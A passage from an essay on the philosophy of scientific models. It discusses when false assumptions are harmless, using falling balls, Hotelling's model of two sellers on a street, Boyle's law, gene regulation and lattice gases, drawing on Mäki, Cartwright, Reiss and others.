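where *g* is 9.8 and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, a standard function on scientific calculators. The steel ball lands after about 2.03 seconds and the table-tennis ball after about 2.86.

The assumption "there is no air resistance" is false for both balls. But air delays the steel ball by only about 0.01 seconds and the table-tennis ball by 0.84 seconds, so whether the delay is small enough to ignore depends on the ball and the accuracy required.

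| Accuracy required | Is the air negligible for the steel ball? | Is it negligible for the table-tennis ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 second, for a rough idea | Yes | Yes |
| Within 0.2 seconds, for a hand-held stopwatch | Yes | No |
| Within 0.001 seconds, for an electronic timer | No | No |

Whether we can ignore the air also depends on which quantity we want to know. Without air, both balls would hit the ground at 19.8 metres per second. In air, the steel ball hits it at about 19.5 and the table-tennis ball at just under 9. Someone who needed the table-tennis ball's fall time only to within a second could ignore the air, but would get its speed wrong by a factor of more than two.

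The simple formula is still useful because we can often show that an effect is small without calculating it exactly. If we had to calculate the fall with air to show that air is negligible, we would already have the better answer and wouldn't need the formula. The steel ball can never go faster than the 19.8 metres per second it would reach without air. At that speed the resistance is (19.8/80)², or about 6 per cent, of the ball's weight. So the ball accelerates at no less than 9.2 metres per second per second, and must land within √(2 × 20/9.2) = 2.09 seconds. The air therefore delays it by at most 0.07 seconds, a small enough error for timing with the stopwatch. The same reasoning gives no limit for the table-tennis ball, because at 19.8 metres per second the resistance would be nearly five times its weight.

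This check relies on knowing how air resistance grows with speed. An economist usually has no comparable law for the effect of foreign trade, and has to estimate that effect from data that many other factors also influence. Her claim that the effect is negligible may be just as true as the physicist's claim about air resistance, but she will have more trouble showing it.

### "True enough"

The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2004) would let us accept the false statement itself. In *True Enough*, she argues that science relies on "felicitous falsehoods", which differ from the facts but are true enough to serve their purpose. For someone timing the fall with a stopwatch, "the steel ball falls as it would in a vacuum" is true enough. Mäki replies that true enough is not good enough. If we accept the statement because its error is negligible, we can instead make the true claim that the error is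 negligible, such as "the air delays the steel ball by less than 0.2 seconds".

For the steel ball, the choice does not affect what anyone should predict, because the same delay determines both whether the vacuum figure is true enough and whether the negligibility claim is true. But Mäki's wording has the practical advantage of specifying the neglected factor and the permitted error, so a critic knows what to measure.

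In a later work, *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) makes the stronger claim that modellers not only may but should neglect some factors, because too much detail hides patterns. Her example is water dripping from a tap. Close to the point where a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the thin neck of water as a line and ignore gravity. This simplified model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Even if someone could do a complete calculation for each liquid, it would not reveal what the liquids have in common.

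Elgin makes a good case that leaving gravity out helps us understand the drop, but it helps only because gravity has a negligible influence at the breaking point. If gravity had a large influence there, real drops would not follow the pattern in the simplified model. So her example also depends on the true claim that gravity's influence there is negligible, which is part of what we learn from the model.

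She also warns against defending models by calling them approximations, because a model can approximate the facts in several ways. It may be slightly wrong in every case, or right in most cases and badly wrong in a few. A model of the car market may be wrong about every buyer and still get total sales right, because the buyers' departures from economic rationality cancel out. In that last case, the true claim is only about total sales, not about why any one person bought a car.

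In *Mirrors without warnings* (2019), Roman Frigg and James Nguyen propose a different way to avoid accepting falsehoods. They argue that we should not interpret scientific models literally, and that we can then keep the principle that only truths are acceptable. Mäki would agree that models should not be read literally. On either view, we still have to specify what a model claims when it is not read literally.

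### Can rewording rescue any assumption?

Suppose a teacher insists on using the vacuum formula for the table-tennis ball. At first he says that the air makes no noticeable difference. When his students show him that the ball landed 0.84 seconds late, he says he meant the formula only for dense objects. When they ask about the table-tennis ball again, he says that air resistance comes in the next chapter and that the sums are much easier without it.

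Everything he says after his first answer is true, but the ball still does not land after 2.02 seconds. Musgrave suspected that assumptions in economics often change in this way. Under criticism, a negligibility assumption becomes a domain assumption and then a merely heuristic one, and nobody notices unless they distinguish the three kinds. So one can nearly always find some true claim behind a false assumption, but it is harder to find one that still supports the conclusion the modeller drew from that assumption.

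Applicability claims are especially easy to abuse, since "this model applies wherever its results are correct" is true of every model. Nicholaos Jones discusses this worry in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* (2013), where he defends the view that idealisations limit the scope of a hypothesis and are never to blame when it is false. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats gas particles as points that do not attract one another, and it fails at high pressures. One chemistry textbook Jones cites presents the law as applying to real gases at about room temperature and pressures of around one atmosphere or less. On his view, a chemist who applied the law at a hundred atmospheres and got a wrong answer should not blame the idealisation.

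Jones acknowledges the concern that such charitable readings could make hypotheses trivially true, and his argument assumes that scientists restrict their hypotheses in a principled way. The textbook's restriction is principled because a chemist can measure the pressure and temperature before she tests the law, so the law can still fail within its stated limits. The teacher's restriction to "dense objects" would also be acceptable if he had said beforehand how dense an object must be for a given fall.

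Rewording has another limit, which Mäki finds in Friedman's comparison with physics. Friedman argued that if physicists may assume a vacuum, economists may assume that firms maximise profits. But the vacuum assumption removes a disturbing influence, and its counterpart in economics is the assumption that firms have no *other* motives. The pursuit of profit corresponds to gravity, because it is the cause the model is supposed to isolate. A physicist who explains a fall by gravity can say that the air hardly matters, but she cannot say the same of gravity. Likewise, an economist who explains prices by the pursuit of profit cannot defend the assumption by saying that it makes little difference whether firms pursue profit.

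She could make a weaker claim, that firms care enough about profit that their other motives have a negligible effect on prices. On Mäki's reading, John Stuart Mill defended the economists of his day this way. The claim may well be true of many industries, but it is about what motivates real firms, so the research that Friedman dismissed is evidence for or against it.

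## When does a false assumption create the result it seems to reveal?

The false assumptions in the last section mostly left something out, such as air, foreign trade or a firm's other motives. Modellers also make false assumptions that add details. An economist may suppose that everyone lives for exactly two periods, or that travel costs follow a certain curve, because the calculation can't be done without such details. These assumptions don't isolate the cause under study from outside influences, and changing one sometimes changes the conclusion.

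### Removing causes and supplying structure

Cartwright separates the two kinds of assumption in *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007, first published in 2005). She starts from Galileo's experiments with balls rolling down a slope. Galileo wanted to know what the pull of the Earth contributes to a body's motion, so he made the slope as smooth as he could to get rid of friction. A **Galilean assumption**, such as zero air resistance, is an idealisation that likewise removes a disturbing cause from a model. Cartwright thinks critics are wrong to complain about these assumptions, because a modeller who left the other causes in could not tell which of them had produced the result.

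Galileo's result is useful elsewhere only if the Earth's pull makes the same contribution there. Cartwright calls a tendency that is stable in this way a **capacity**. She contrasts Galileo with an engineer who tests a prototype. The engineer copies the conditions of real use as closely as possible, and learns only what the device will do in those conditions. Galileo's result applies almost everywhere, but it is not enough to predict how a particular leaf will fall.

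One of Cartwright's economic examples is Christopher Pissarides's model of unemployment. Workers in the model lose skills while they are out of work, so firms expect less profit from hiring and create fewer jobs. Unemployment in one period then depends on unemployment in the period before, but only if workers lose skills. Cartwright takes the model to be aimed at a capacity, namely what skill loss contributes to persistence, rather than at showing that unemployment will persist wherever skills decay. But she counts some sixteen assumptions in the first of Pissarides's six imaginary economies, and she doubts that economists need such long lists only to keep other causes out.

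A **structural assumption** gives a model a particular form so that the modeller can derive a conclusion from it. According to Cartwright, economists make so many of these assumptions because they share only a few general principles, such as that people choose what they most prefer. Nothing about jobs or wages follows from these principles until someone specifies what people want and what they can choose between. Almost any principle with more content is controversial among economists, so they leave it out and derive their results from the details of the model's imaginary economy instead.

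Robert Lucas's model of money shows how specific these details can be. Everyone in it lives for two periods and works only in the first. Nobody can store what they produce. The young sell goods to the old in two separate markets that can't communicate, and a random share of the young goes to each. When a young worker sees a high price, she can't tell whether the government has issued more money or whether few other workers have come to her market. She therefore works more when the money supply rises, although the extra money has made nobody richer. Lucas concluded that poor information about money can change real output. But his central equation holds only for an economy with this exact structure, and the derivation doesn't show what poor information would do in an economy with thirty markets and people of all ages.

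Cartwright compares this with a flawed experiment. Suppose a physicist wants to know how a body moves when left to itself. For convenience, she confines it to the surface of a sphere, then removes friction and every other force along that surface. The body travels in a great circle, like a ship following the equator. Inertia and the shape of the surface together produce this path, so she would be wrong to conclude that undisturbed bodies naturally move in circles, even though she has eliminated all the disturbing forces.

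Models are more prone to this error than experiments. A psychologist who runs a study in two rooms usually has good reason to think that the number of rooms doesn't affect the result. In a model, however, every result follows from the assumptions, and readers can often see from the derivation that it uses the model's particular structure. Cartwright does not see how a derivation can be evidence for a tendency when a structural assumption is essential to it.

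She is careful about how often this strong conclusion applies. Economists do test whether their results survive changes in assumptions, but she thinks they mostly change the Galilean ones, because those concern causes that interest them, and so they seldom find out how much the structure matters. As a remedy, she wants modellers to be more rigorous by setting out every assumption, establishing which ones the derivation needs, and seeing how far each can change before the result does. Economists have done this for one famous model, and their findings support her view.

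### Two sellers on a street

In 1929 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked where two competing sellers would put their shops. In his model, customers are spread evenly along a street of length 1. One seller's shop is at distance *a* from the left end, and the other's is at distance *b* from the right end. They sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Every customer buys one unit from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. The sellers first choose their locations and then their prices.

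Suppose that a trip costs *c* times its length. If the left seller charges *p* and the right seller charges *q*, a customer who lives between the shops, at distance *x* from the left end, is indifferent between them when

*p* + *c*(*x* − *a*) = *q* + *c*(1 − *b* − *x*)

Everyone to the left of this customer buys from the left seller. If we count all the customers together as 1, the left seller's share is therefore

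*x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 + (*q* − *p*)/2*c*

and the profit is *p* × *x*. The price that earns the left seller most is *p* = (*q* + *c*(1 + *a* − *b*))/2, and the same reasoning for the right seller gives *q* = (*p* + *c*(1 − *a* + *b*))/2. Both hold at once when *p* = *c*(1 + (*a* − *b*)/3) and *q* = *c*(1 − (*a* − *b*)/3). The left seller's profit is then

*c*/2 × (1 + (*a* − *b*)/3)²

The left seller's profit grows as *a* grows. If the shops start at opposite ends of the street and the left seller moves a quarter of the way along it, that seller's profit rises from 0.50*c* to about 0.59*c*. The right seller has the same incentive to move inward. Hotelling concluded that the two would end up close together, and economists have since used his model to explain why rival shops, products and political parties are so alike.

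Now suppose that a trip costs *c* times the *square* of its length. Walking the whole street still costs *c*, but walking half of it costs only a quarter of *c*, where before it cost half. Everything else stays the same. The same steps now give the left seller a profit of

*c*/18 × (1 − *a* − *b*)(3 + *a* − *b*)²

With both shops at the ends, the left seller's profit is again 0.50*c*, but it falls to 0.44*c* if that seller moves a quarter of the way along the street. Wherever the rival is, each seller now earns more by moving farther from it, so they settle at opposite ends.

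The prices explain the reversal.

| | Both shops at the ends | Left shop moves to 0.25, cost proportional to distance | Left shop moves to 0.25, cost proportional to distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left seller's share of customers | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Left seller's price | 1.00*c* | 1.08*c* | 0.81*c* |
| Right seller's price | 1.00*c* | 0.92*c* | 0.69*c* |
| Left seller's profit | 0.50*c* | 0.59*c* | 0.44*c* |

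The move wins the same customers in both cases, so the difference in profit comes entirely from the price. When costs are proportional to distance, a given price cut wins the same number of customers however far apart the shops are. When costs rise with the square of distance, customers between the shops have less reason to prefer either one as the shops get closer. At a distance of 0.75, the same price cut wins a third more customers than at a distance of 1. Both sellers therefore cut their prices, and the left seller loses more from the lower price than it gains from the extra customers.

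Moving inwards brings a seller's shop closer to the rival's customers, but it can also start a price war. Hotelling's assumption that a trip costs *c* times its length prevents the price war for moderate moves, though this isn't obvious from the assumption itself.

### When the shops come close together

Hotelling's conclusion does not follow even if his assumption about travel costs is true. The formulas above apply only if each seller keeps some of the customers, but a seller may prefer to cut the price so far that even people living next to the rival shop travel to buy from the cheaper one.

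Suppose each shop is 0.4 from its end of the street, so that the two are 0.2 apart. According to the formulas, each seller charges *c* and earns 0.5*c*. But if the left seller charges just under 0.8*c*, a customer at the right shop's door saves slightly more than the 0.2*c* that the walk costs. Everyone on the street then buys from the left seller, who earns almost 0.8*c*. The right seller will then cut its price too.

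Prices do not settle at some low level either. Suppose the left seller has come down to 0.4*c*. To take the whole street, the right seller would have to charge less than 0.2*c*, and so would earn less than 0.2*c*. The right seller can earn more, about 0.24*c*, by charging just under 0.6*c* and keeping only the 40 per cent of customers beyond the right shop. The left seller then does best by lowering the price slightly and taking the whole street, and the undercutting starts again. At every pair of prices, at least one seller wants to change. When the shops are equally far from their ends of the street, this is true whenever they are more than a quarter of the way in.

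d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, established that the model has this flaw. Economists had named Hotelling's conclusion the Principle of Minimum Differentiation, and d'Aspremont and colleagues declared it invalid, because nothing follows about sellers gathering at the centre if they have no stable prices once they get near it. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, confirm that stable prices exist for only a limited set of locations, unless sellers are allowed to choose prices at random. They also credit William Vickrey with spotting the problem in 1964. The move in the table, to 0.25 with the rival still at the end, falls inside the safe range, so the figure of 0.59*c* stands. It supports a short move inwards and nothing more.

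The principle would still fail with a different choice of travel costs. In *Product differences and prices*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed that, under assumptions like Hotelling's, sellers cannot tend to gather if stable prices exist for all locations. The two conflict because sellers who offer the same product at the same spot will undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production, which leaves them with no profit and a reason to move apart.

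### Recognising a structural assumption

It would help if we could tell which assumptions are dangerous before redoing the algebra. The philosopher Julian Reiss offers a way to do this in *The explanation paradox* (2012), where Hotelling's model is his main example. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *It's Just a Feeling*, summarise the three marks by which he recognises a Galilean assumption:

- It concerns a quantity, which can be larger or smaller, and not a category.
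- The quantity has a natural zero.
- The factor it deals with is absent from the resulting model, whereas other false assumptions remain conspicuously present.

Zero air resistance has all three marks. Air resistance can vary in strength, it can be zero, and the equation for a fall in a vacuum has no term for it. Hotelling's assumption about travel costs seems to have none of them. Trips must cost something or location would not matter, no particular shape of cost curve counts as "zero", and the travel cost term, *c*, appears in every formula. Reiss concludes that few of Hotelling's assumptions remove disturbing causes, and that most economic models are therefore unlike Galileo's experiments.

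In *On a paradox of truth*, Mäki replies that these assumptions remove many factors. Putting the shops on a line removes whatever lies to either side of it. Making travel costs proportional to distance removes congestion and the cost of loading and unloading. Assuming that everyone buys exactly one unit removes the effect of price on how much people buy. He also sees no reason why a line without thickness should differ in kind from a planet that physicists treat as a point.

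Mäki seems right about the line and about demand. How strongly buyers respond to price is a quantity with a natural zero, and Hotelling set it to zero. But the travel costs create a difficulty for both philosophers. If we write the cost of a trip of length *d* as *cd* + *kd*², Hotelling's assumption becomes *k* = 0. It now sets a quantity to its natural zero, and the *k* term drops out of the equations. This makes the assumption Galilean by Reiss's marks, though nothing about the street has changed. The marks therefore depend too much on how someone writes an assumption down.

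The same example counts against Mäki's defence. He is correct that the assumption removes causes, but one of them is the increase in price competition when firms are closer together, which is a large part of how location affects profit. An assumption that removes a cause can still produce the result if that cause is part of the mechanism under study. Cartwright's slower but safer approach is to change the assumption, repeat the derivation and see what happens to the conclusion.

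### Reiss's trilemma

Reiss uses Hotelling's model to illustrate a more general puzzle. He finds that many people who write about economics accept three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain.
3. Only true accounts explain.

Other philosophers have tried to resolve the paradox by rejecting one of its three claims. Reiss thinks all these attempts fail and it is likely to remain.

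Mäki rejects the claim that economic models are false, which is consistent with his account of von Thünen's model, but he does not say that all or even most of them are true. An astronomer who treats the planets as points can explain facts about the solar system, and would not explain them any better if the planets shrank. Reiss objects that we can't tell by inspecting a model which of its assumptions are responsible for the result, so we don't know where to look for the truth in it. Mäki answers that this is a problem about what we can know, and that a model may contain a truth whether or not anyone can identify it.

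Mäki's distinction is sound, but a truth that nobody can locate in the model doesn't help someone decide where to open a shop. Mäki admits that the distinction would be useless if economists could never tell a better model from a worse one, but he doubts that they are in that position. The history of Hotelling's model supports his view, because calculation showed which assumption mattered after inspection had failed to.

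Alexandrova and Northcott instead deny that the idealised models of rational choice that dominate economics provide explanations. They share Reiss's doubts about isolation but not his reasons. They think an assumption that lacks the three marks might still help to isolate a cause, but they see no evidence that economists have isolated any. If a model had revealed a capacity, we could combine our knowledge of it with what we know about other causes to predict what will happen, as physicists do with gravity and air resistance.

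Alexandrova and Northcott's test case is auction design, where mistakes are expensive and hard to hide. According to standard models, bidders in an open auction learn from one another's bids, so the goods are more likely to go to whoever values them most. But this can change when some items are worth more together than apart, as two neighbouring plots might be to a builder. They report that small details like this, which the models leave out, set off a chain of further effects. Careful designers therefore relied on experiments and used the models mainly as a source of hypotheses.

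Alexandrova and Northcott also try to explain why so many economists feel that the models are explanatory. A model can make an outcome less surprising, and people easily mistake this for finding its cause. Students of game theory start to see games everywhere. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the "aha" of understanding to an orgasm. Evolution gave us the first to make us form theories and the second to make us have children, but neither feeling guarantees the result. Hotelling's model supports Alexandrova and Northcott, because many economists find it explanatory even though its best-known conclusion does not follow from its assumptions.

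They are less convincing when they call the switch to squared costs a very small tweak to an apparently peripheral assumption. It is a small change to the equations, but it alters how strongly the sellers compete on price, and price is half of what determines their profit. The reversal shows that the popular story about Hotelling's street covers only one of the two effects at work, but it doesn't show that the effects are unreal.

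The third way out is to deny that only true accounts explain. Reiss attributes this view to Sugden, who argues in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009) that we can draw conclusions about our own world from a model of an imaginary one if the imaginary world is credible enough. Mäki questions the attribution, because Sugden concedes only that models look absurdly unrealistic, not that they are false. In any case, we cannot use credibility to determine what happens on Hotelling's street. A street where every step is equally tiring seems about as credible as one where long walks are disproportionately tiring, but the sellers move together on the first and apart on the second.

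Much of this dispute arises because people say that "the model" is false, or that it explains something, without saying which claim they mean. People attribute at least three different claims to Hotelling.

| Claim | Cost proportional to distance | Cost proportional to distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| If prices stay the same, a seller who moves towards the rival gains customers | True | True |
| If both sellers then adjust their prices, one who moves in from the end of the street earns more | True for short moves | False |
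| Both sellers settle side by side in the middle | Does not follow | False |

Alexandrova and Northcott are right that the model does not explain why rival shops stand side by side. But it can still contain a truth, as Mäki argues, because the claim about customers still holds after the change in travel costs. If both sellers keep charging *c*, the left seller's move to 0.25 raises its share from 50 to 62.5 per cent on either street. Whether this tendency operates on a real street depends on whether people there go to the nearer shop when prices are equal.

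### The same assumption in another model

Von Thünen also assumed that transport costs rise in proportion to distance. Suppose instead that they rise with the square of the distance, so that moving a tonne ten kilometres still costs $50 but moving it twenty costs $200. The rents per hectare for vegetables, grain and ranching become 600 − 5*m*², 300 − *m*² and 120 − 0.2*m*². Vegetables now give way to grain at 8.7 kilometres instead of 7.5, grain gives way to ranching at 15 instead of 22.5, and farming stops at about 24 instead of 60. The wrong cost curve would badly mislead a planner who needed the outer boundary, but the rings come in the same order, and rent still falls with distance.

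So the same false assumption can be harmless in one model and decisive in another. In von Thünen's model, distance affects rent only through freight costs, so rent falls with distance as long as those costs rise with it. In Hotelling's model, a seller's location affects profit in two opposing ways, and the travel costs determine which is stronger. An assumption about the shape of a curve deserves the most suspicion when the result depends on the balance between opposing effects. Cartwright's warning therefore applies to particular derivations, and each one needs to be examined. The reversal in Hotelling's model is no reason to think von Thünen failed to isolate the effect of distance.

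A modeller can still isolate a cause on Hotelling's street. To study the pull of customers on its own, the modeller can hold prices fixed, which is a Galilean assumption in Cartwright's sense because it removes price competition. Two kiosks that sell a newspaper with the price printed on it come close to this. With prices fixed, each seller gains by moving towards the other under either kind of travel cost, and both end up in the middle of the street.

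Political parties charge voters nothing, so the objection about price wars does not apply to them. If voters are spread evenly from left to right and each supports the nearer of two parties, both parties gain by moving towards the centre. Alexandrova and Northcott point out that real parties rarely have identical platforms. This refutes the prediction that the parties will meet at the centre, but they may still be drawn towards it while other causes, such as party activists or the fear of losing loyal voters, keep them apart. To find out, we would need evidence from elections, such as whether parties that move towards the centre gain votes there and how many they lose elsewhere.

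## Can the false parts of a model be separated from the true ones?

Mäki's defence of von Thünen assumes that we can tell a model's true parts from its false ones. This can be hard. In Hotelling's street model, a single assumption about travel costs removed some causes and also helped to produce the result. Some philosophers doubt that most models can be divided in this way.

The best-known argument that they can be separated comes from Strevens's book *Depth* (2008), and his paper *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* builds on it. He holds that the idealisations in a good explanation distort only factors that make no difference to what the model explains. By his test, a factor makes no difference if a completely accurate account of the causes at work still implies that the phenomenon occurs after the factor is taken out. A modeller can then misdescribe that factor without harming the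 explanation. Strevens admits that scientists almost never have such an account, and he uses it only to explain how an idealised model relates to the truth.

### Collisions and chance

One of his examples is Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a thin gas at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Physicists often explain this with a model in which the molecules never collide with one another, although each molecule in the air around us collides with others billions of times a second.

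Suppose a molecule of mass *m* moves back and forth at speed *u* between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length *L*. It hits the right-hand wall once every 2*L*/*u* seconds, and each hit reverses its momentum, a change of 2*mu*. The average force on the wall is therefore *mu*²/*L*. Dividing by the wall's area, *L*², gives a pressure of *mu*²/*L*³, and *L*³ is the volume of the box. For all the molecules together,

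pressure × volume = the sum of *mu*² over all the molecules

The right-hand side depends on the temperature but not on the size of the box, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. If two molecules collide, one may speed up while the other slows down, but their total energy stays the same. The sum therefore also stays the same on average, and Boyle's law follows with or without collisions.

Collisions do make a difference to how quickly a gas spreads. In perfectly still air, perfume would take hours or even days to spread across a room, because its molecules keep hitting air molecules. Without collisions, it would arrive in a few hundredths of a second. So, as with air resistance and the two falling balls, whether a factor makes a difference depends on what we want to explain and how precisely. For example, the size of the molecules slightly changes the pressure in a bicycle pump, but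 the pressure still roughly doubles when the volume halves.

Strevens thinks that modellers state such falsehoods openly, instead of just leaving collisions out, partly to tell readers that collisions contribute nothing to the explanation.

Some causes are harder to remove because no single number in the model stands for them. Strevens discusses the gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia. Two copies of it cause severe illness, but one copy protects against malaria, so natural selection keeps the gene fairly common where malaria is widespread. Biologists explain this with a model that leaves out genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. They cannot set drift to zero directly, because chance is part of how parents pass on their genes, so they consider what happens as the population grows without limit.

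Suppose we expect 60 per cent of the next generation to carry some variant, and each individual is an independent draw. The actual share will typically miss 60 per cent by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10 and by about 1.5 in a population of 1,000, and this chance variation, called drift, disappears as the population approaches infinity. Drift makes no difference to whether the sickling gene persists in a population of millions. But in an isolated village of a few families, the gene could easily vanish by chance, and a model without drift could not explain the loss.

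### Models that nobody started by stripping down

Till Grüne-Yanoff gives three arguments against Mäki in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*. The first is that experimenters can say what they have removed from an earlier setup, while economic modellers usually have no such starting point. In 1988 Vernon Smith and two other economists set up a laboratory market in which every investor faced the same uncertain dividends. Investors in earlier experiments had received different dividends, and the three wanted to know whether people would still trade without that difference. Thomas Schelling, by contrast, worked out his model of segregation by moving coins around a board, not by recording facts about real cities and then removing some. Vito Volterra wrote his equations for predators and prey among Mediterranean fish without first studying the fish.

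Grüne-Yanoff also argues that modellers don't go through a process of removal, so they miss what experimenters learn when real materials, such as the agronomist's fertiliser, behave unexpectedly. Schelling could choose any board and rules he liked because no real material limited his choice.

Mäki had an answer to both arguments by 2009, when he wrote that "the precise way in which isolations are implemented is inessential". He cares only whether other factors have no influence in the finished model. This is a good answer, because how someone arrived at a model doesn't affect whether the cause it describes operates in the world. The calculation for the falling keys would be just as useful if its inventor had worked it out as an algebra exercise.

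Grüne-Yanoff's remaining argument is about the finished model, so Mäki's answer doesn't address it. To isolate a cause, a modeller may make false assumptions about its surroundings but not about the cause itself. Grüne-Yanoff argues that modellers very often idealise the cause too.

### A graduate with two job offers

Strevens's view has a controversial application in economics. *Depth*, a summary of his book in The Montreal Review, says that human irrationality makes no difference to certain economic phenomena, because people behave almost rationally in some narrow circumstances. Grüne-Yanoff's main example is an assumption about rational people that economists cannot easily remove.

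Economists who explain people's choices by their preferences usually assume that these preferences are **complete**, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people's preferences are often incomplete. Suppose a graduate has one offer from an orchestra and another from a law firm that pays £70,000, and she prefers neither. She isn't indifferent, because then an extra £1,000 from the law firm would make her prefer its offer, and it doesn't.

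Economists represent preferences with a **utility function**, which assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Suppose the orchestra gets 50. The law firm's offer can't get more or less than 50, since she prefers neither job. It can't get exactly 50 either, because the offer with the extra £1,000 would then get more than 50, and she doesn't prefer that offer to the orchestra. So no utility function can represent her preferences.

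On Mäki's reading, the completeness assumption removes the searching and weighing that people do when they cannot compare their options. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the assumption also helps define what the model is about. A physicist who adds air resistance back still has an equation for a falling body, but an economist who drops completeness loses the utility function, and with it the standard accounts of demand, equilibrium in games and social welfare. We also have no reason to think that incompleteness acts as a separate force alongside preferences, as air resistance acts alongside gravity.

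He mentions in a note that some economists instead represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and count a person as preferring an option only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the graduate has two functions, which both give the orchestra 50. The first gives the law firm one point for every £1,000 of salary, and the second gives it half a point. At £70,000 the law firm gets 70 and 35, and at £71,000 it gets 71 and 35.5. At both salaries the first function ranks the law firm higher and the second ranks the orchestra higher, so she still has no preference. Below £50,000 both functions rank the orchestra higher, and above £100,000 both rank the law firm higher.

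In this small case, the claim that higher pay attracts people to a job survives in a weaker form. If the graduate's preferences were complete, she would change her mind at one particular salary. Instead, her preferences don't determine what she does within a £50,000 range, so an economist couldn't use them to predict whether she would switch if the salary rose from £60,000 to £80,000. In 2011, Grüne-Yanoff thought it unclear what would replace demand functions or equilibria on this approach, so economists could not assume that their other results would survive.

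He concludes that isolation is one way for a model to succeed, and that we can test for it by asking whether any deliberately false assumption is about the cause the modeller wants to isolate. The test is useful but rather strict. Von Thünen's model would fail it because his farmers always maximise their income, yet we can learn something from the model about how distance affects rent.

### How a cell switches on a gene

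Economists might blame their false assumptions on ignorance, since nobody knows exactly how people choose, but molecular biologists often misdescribe mechanisms they understand. *The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation* (Love and Nathan, 2015) examines the standard explanation of how a cell switches on a gene. In the usual diagram, a molecule called a transcription factor attaches to the DNA near the start of the gene. The cell then copies the gene into RNA and uses the RNA to make a protein.

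Love and Nathan find three faults in this picture:

- The molecule doesn't act alone. Several molecules attach to the DNA together, as a complex.
- No particular complex makes a difference. Complexes keep falling off the DNA and others of the same kind replace them, so if one were missing, another would take its place.
- The diagram leaves out something that does make a difference, the concentration of transcription factors in the cell relative to repressors, which keep the gene off when they attach to the same site.

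They imagine a gene that switches on only if transcription factors outnumber repressors by at least three to one. If both attach to the gene's binding site equally easily, transcription factors occupy it three-quarters of the time at that ratio. At two to one they occupy it only two-thirds of the time, and the gene stays off. The diagram is the same at both ratios. Someone who took the diagram literally would expect the gene to switch off if the attached molecule were missing, and to stay on if a third of the cell's other transcription factors disappeared. Both predictions would be wrong.

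According to Love and Nathan, biologists already know about concentrations and still use the diagram, so it isn't a sketch to be filled in as biology advances. Love and Nathan also deny that the diagram merely leaves things out. The caption of one such diagram reads "a transcription factor molecule binds to DNA", so the model commentary is wrong as well as the picture.

Their own solution is that biologists explain gene expression with several models that cannot all be true. The simple diagram applies to a great many genes, while a model that includes concentrations describes particular cases more accurately. They accept that if we rely on inconsistent models, we have to be more cautious about what we infer about the world from any one of them.

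Part of the diagram is still right. It correctly implies that the gene would stop responding to the transcription factor if a biologist deleted the stretch of DNA where the factor attaches. So the diagram identifies some parts of the mechanism and the order in which they act, but it is wrong about what switches the gene on. Biologists can separate the true parts from the false one only because they know about concentrations from other research.

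### Distorting the whole target

In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) denies that most idealised models can be separated into true and false parts. Scientists often need false assumptions to use a mathematical technique, and they then describe everything about the target in terms of that technique. Rice argues that removing the assumptions would leave no accurate part of the model behind.

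One of Rice's examples is the ideal gas. Physicists assume that the molecules' velocities are independent of one another so that they can describe the velocities with a bell curve. Rice thinks we cannot really say which parts of the ideal gas law are accurate. But we can for pressure, because the calculation for Boyle's law needed only the molecules' total energy and would work for any distribution of speeds that was the same in every direction. Doyle, Egan and colleagues call the interpretation of this law the front line of the debate about truth and understanding, and complain that confusions about the science have harmed the discussion.

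Rice also objects that models without drift distort something that makes a difference in every real population. Drift does affect the exact frequency of a gene in all of them, but Strevens needs to claim only that drift doesn't affect whether the sickling gene persists in a large population.

Rice gives a better example in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the lattice gas, a model physicists use to study how fluids flow. It consists of identical points on a grid where each place has six neighbours. Each point has a direction, and moves one place that way at every tick of a clock. When points meet at a place and their momenta add up to zero, as when two collide head-on, they turn by 60 degrees before moving on. With enough points and enough ticks, these rules reproduce many of the large-scale behaviours of real fluids.

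Water molecules, unlike the model's particles, have size and shape, attract one another, and can move in any direction at any speed. Rice explains the model's success by **universality**, the fact that systems with very different parts can share the same large-scale behaviour. Such systems form a universality class. If the lattice gas and water belong to the same class, the model can show how the flow depends on viscosity, even though this dependence has different causes in the model and in water.

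The model does conserve momentum, though, as colliding water molecules do. Two points that meet head-on have a total momentum of zero. After both turn by 60 degrees, they still move in opposite directions, so the total is still zero. Physicists had earlier tried a square grid, but the flow on it depended on its direction relative to the grid, which does not happen in water. A grid with six directions avoids this fault.

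So we can extract a true claim from the lattice gas. Fluids flow as they do partly because their parts pass momentum to their neighbours without losing any, and because no direction is special. This claim is very abstract and leaves out what the parts are, so Rice is right that the model doesn't describe them accurately. He also accepts that physicists can sometimes prove which features matter to a shared behaviour and which do not.

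Universality helps much less where nobody has such a proof. Rice allows a universality class to contain just one model and one target, and he doesn't require anyone to explain why they behave alike. In that case, being in the same class means little more than that the model has fitted the target so far, which is a weak reason to expect it to fit under new conditions.

The false parts of his main biological example are easier to separate from the true ones than he suggests. Eiders are sea ducks, and some winter in the Arctic, where they dive for mussels. They gain the most net energy from diving when the current is slack, in the middle of their foraging period, but they often dive most at the beginning and the end. In 2010, Heath and two colleagues studied this puzzle by dividing a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step an imaginary duck could dive, rest on the water or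 climb onto the ice. They tracked its stomach contents and energy stores, and calculated which sequence of choices would gain it the most energy. The result matched the real ducks better than calculations that considered only the time available or only the net energy gained from diving. They concluded that the ducks' behaviour reflects a trade-off between the energy used in diving, the time needed for digestion and the tides.

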